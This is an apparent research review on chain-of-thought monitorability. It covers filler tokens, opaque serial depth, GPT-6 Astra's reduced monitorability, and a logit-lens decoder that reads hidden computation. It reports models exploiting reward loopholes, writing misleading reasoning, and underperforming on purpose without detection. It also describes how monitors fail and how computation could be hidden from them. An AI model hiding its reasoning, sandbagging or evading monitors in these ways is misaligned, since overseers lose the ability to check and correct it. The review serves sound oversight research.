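Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's text to contain useful reasoning. On hard tasks, a model may need to write out its steps to succeed. On easier tasks, it may write them out anyway, but the researchers consider this tendency less reliable because training could remove it. Filler tokens slightly weaken the first reason, because the extra positions let some models solve problems they would otherwise get right only by writing out steps. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that the text might contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stayed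 hidden.

A monitor could flag a row of dots with a simple rule. Ordinary sentences also give a model positions to compute in, and they are a greater concern because they are harder to flag. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Claude Opus 4.5, including several lists of ordinary words, and almost all of them helped. But the study did not test natural reasoning text as filler, so it is still an inference that a normal chain of thought can hide computation as dots can.

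Their closest experiment gave a mostly negative result. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of math questions, with rewards meant to make it work on the second question while writing about the first. The model never did this and exploited loopholes in the rewards instead. In a separate experiment with single questions, it learned to write reasoning that misled another model while still answering correctly itself.

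### How long a hidden chain can be

Filler adds no serial depth, so a long derivation in which each step depends on the last may still have to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable result and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that it is at most

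11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. The logarithm comes from attention, which can add up numbers from all T positions in pairs, so doubling the number of positions requires only one more round.

The formula implies that adding 100 dots to a 1,000-token prompt raises the limit from about 11,521 operations to 11,524. The three extra operations only complete the longer sums, and they are far too few for another step of reasoning, since a single layer uses well over a hundred. If the model instead writes 100 tokens of reasoning, it can go through nearly the full depth 100 times, but each pass produces a token that a reader can see.

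The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many rounds, passing both words and vectors from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's limit at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

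In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, and if its developers have not since added new symbols or made it treat the tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, an abstract chain of thought written in invented symbols multiplies the model's opaque serial depth by the number of reasoning steps. Sheffield and colleagues find that, among open models that reason in ordinary text, this depth has grown slowly in recent years and does not exceed 17,000 operations in any model.

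The rule would count a row of dots that a model writes itself as readable, because dots are ordinary tokens. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee an informative chain of thought.

The depth measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose also limits only serial work. It allows vast amounts of parallel work, which filler increases. A depth limit therefore protects against misbehavior that requires a long chain of dependent steps, but not against misbehavior that a model can plan in a few steps or by considering many options at once.

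Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is a possible exception, because deciding to give a wrong answer may take very little reasoning. Overseers particularly need the reasoning text in this case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a monitor that sees only a model's actions can hardly tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability.

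### Small gains and the work done without filler

Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems, that their tasks are synthetic, and that they have not shown a model evading a monitor in a realistic setting. They found that filler can help a model serve a second, unstated objective while answering the question, though only for simple, artificial objectives.

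However, uplift measures only part of a model's hidden computation. Claude Opus 4.5 solved most of the four-digit multiplications when it answered immediately, and filler added only about ten points, so most of the hidden computation happened without filler. Total hidden computation matters more for monitoring than uplift, because an overseer needs to know how hard a task the model can complete without writing anything informative.

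The recent change in this total is larger than any filler result. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that its time horizon (a measure of how long a task it can complete) may have grown about tenfold without a chain of thought.

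OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention filler tokens. The system card attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, that leave out evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length from the two models, the difference largely disappeared on some tests, but only when the chains were long, and it remained on two others. In those two tests, the experimenters had made a change that influenced Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated.

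OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. The company infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of such tasks is growing. When testers told Astra to underperform without being caught, it could do so.

The cause of the drop in monitorability is disputed. Kahn reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers and, unlike filler, can add serial depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the company's current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. They call the cause unclear but consider greater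 depth a plausible contributor.

OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. This does not rule out architecture as a contributor to the overall drop. The company also found that control over the chain of thought increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

### Reading the vectors instead of the dots

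OpenAI is investigating alternatives to monitoring the chain of thought, such as monitors that read a model's activations, the vectors inside the network. Brauer and colleagues show what such a monitor might look like for filler tokens. Their decoder uses the vectors at the filler positions to predict which intermediate values the model used. It requires neither training nor a set of problems with known answers.

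1. The researchers run the model and record the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. They apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers, which gives a probability for each of about 129,000 tokens at every layer and position. From each probability, they subtract its average over all the problems.
3. They add up the remainders across layers and positions and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
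4. They give this list to a second language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was reasoning about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

In symbols, a token t gets roughly the score

score(t) = Σ [p(t) − p̄(t)]

where p(t) is its probability at one layer and position, p̄(t) is the average at the same place over all problems, and the sum runs over layers and positions. The subtraction removes tokens that rank highly whatever the question, such as formatting marks. If the question asks for the atomic number of iridium plus that of bromine, 77 and 35 should remain, perhaps together with fragments of the elements' names.

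The table shows how often the correct value was among the top two candidates. These are the two highest-scoring tokens of the right type (numbers or words) or, when a judge is used, the judge's first two guesses. On the two-fact questions, both facts had to be among the top two.

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
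| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy to about 1%, so the decoder does far better than chance. Its wrong answers were usually another number from the same calculation or off by one. But the figures cover only problems the model answered correctly, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which those were.

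The judge makes the largest difference on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions. To find out why, Brauer and colleagues removed every word from the list, leaving only the numbers. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge. When they restored the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet scored 39.2%. On Kimi K2, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 73.1% without the words and to 28.2% with the random numbers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge mainly selects from candidates in the list and uses the words to decide between them.

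The 39.2% also suggests that Sonnet can often work out both numbers from the words alone. If "iridium" is in the list, for example, a judge that knows some chemistry can supply 77. An overseer with the question could do the same without looking inside the model, so the scores with a judge probably overstate what the hidden vectors add. The equations give cleaner evidence because their variable names are nonsense, so outside knowledge doesn't help. The judge adds almost nothing there, yet the decoder finds the middle value of the calculation 82% of the time.

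### Where the decoder may fail

Every value in these tests has a short name, such as a number, an element or a city, but an intention to deceive has no single token that the logit lens could pick out. Brauer and colleagues think a capable judge might infer such an intention from related words, but they have not tested this. Their method also misses computation in the attention patterns or in parts of the vectors that the output layer doesn't read.

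The decoder succeeded on models that had no incentive to hide their computation. A developer or an attacker might train a model to spread its computation thinly across positions, or to make it look like the normal processing of dots. This result doesn't show that the decoder would work on such a model.

An overseer also needs access to the hidden vectors, which only the developers have for Claude, Gemini and GPT. The second stage would be difficult to use in everyday monitoring because it compares each problem with the average over many problems of the same form. Everyday requests vary widely, so a monitor would need some other baseline.

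Filler may sometimes change a model's answers without leaving anything to decode. If filler acts only as a cue, as it may for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, a decoder that found nothing would be correct.

Brauer and colleagues claim only that activation monitoring can partly close the gap on tasks like theirs. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predict that the methods will become less effective as models grow.

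### The incentive to compute silently

Hidden computation could become more common because it may cost less to run. A model's speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth (how fast the hardware can move data from memory) when it writes its reasoning token by token, but mostly on arithmetic speed when it processes a supplied row of tokens. Baherwani and colleagues point out that chips are gaining arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth. Shifting work from written tokens to supplied ones could therefore save money, although the amount would depend on the length of the text and how the provider runs the model.

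Developers also have a competitive reason to use hidden computation. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the model's steps, which a row of dots does not. Kahn describes the same two incentives for looped transformers, which in some studies matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

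These incentives favor silent computation, but filler may not be the best way to get it. Baherwani and colleagues failed to train a lasting benefit from filler into Qwen3-235B. A developer looking for efficiency may prefer looping, which would add serial depth and so weaken the main argument against concern. For example, repeating the whole network four times before each token would make the longest hidden chain four times as long.

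Pachocki says that OpenAI limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. Several safety experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the opaque serial depth of their models, which they can calculate from the design before training starts. Such a report would reveal heavy looping but not an improvement in a model's ability to use filler, because the model's depth would stay the same.

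### What small models can stand in for

Researchers often study a risky behavior in a small open model because they can train it with little compute and inspect every part of it. This works less well for filler, since the clearest gains in models not trained to use it occur at hundreds of billions of parameters. A small model's failure to benefit from filler is therefore weak evidence about a large one. For example, the language models tested in 2023 failed to benefit from filler, but DeepSeek V3 does benefit.

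A small model trained to use filler is a different kind of substitute. Pfau and colleagues trained their network on written solutions that showed it what to compute at each position. Their results can show what the architecture can do and which training signals are enough, but not whether a large model would learn the ability from ordinary text or arrange the computation in the same way. If filler helps a small model that wasn't trained to use it, that isn't a sure sign of the same behavior either, because the filler may only be acting as a cue.

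Small trained models are still useful for testing decoders. If researchers know which sums a network should compute at its dots, they can check whether a decoder finds them. They could also train the network to hide those sums and measure how much worse the decoder does, which would begin to show how well decoders work on uncooperative models. With a small model that does not use filler, researchers can measure only how often a monitor raises false alarms. To measure how often it catches hidden computation that a model was not trained to do, they need models that do such computation. Of these, Brauer and colleagues have tested their decoder only on DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.
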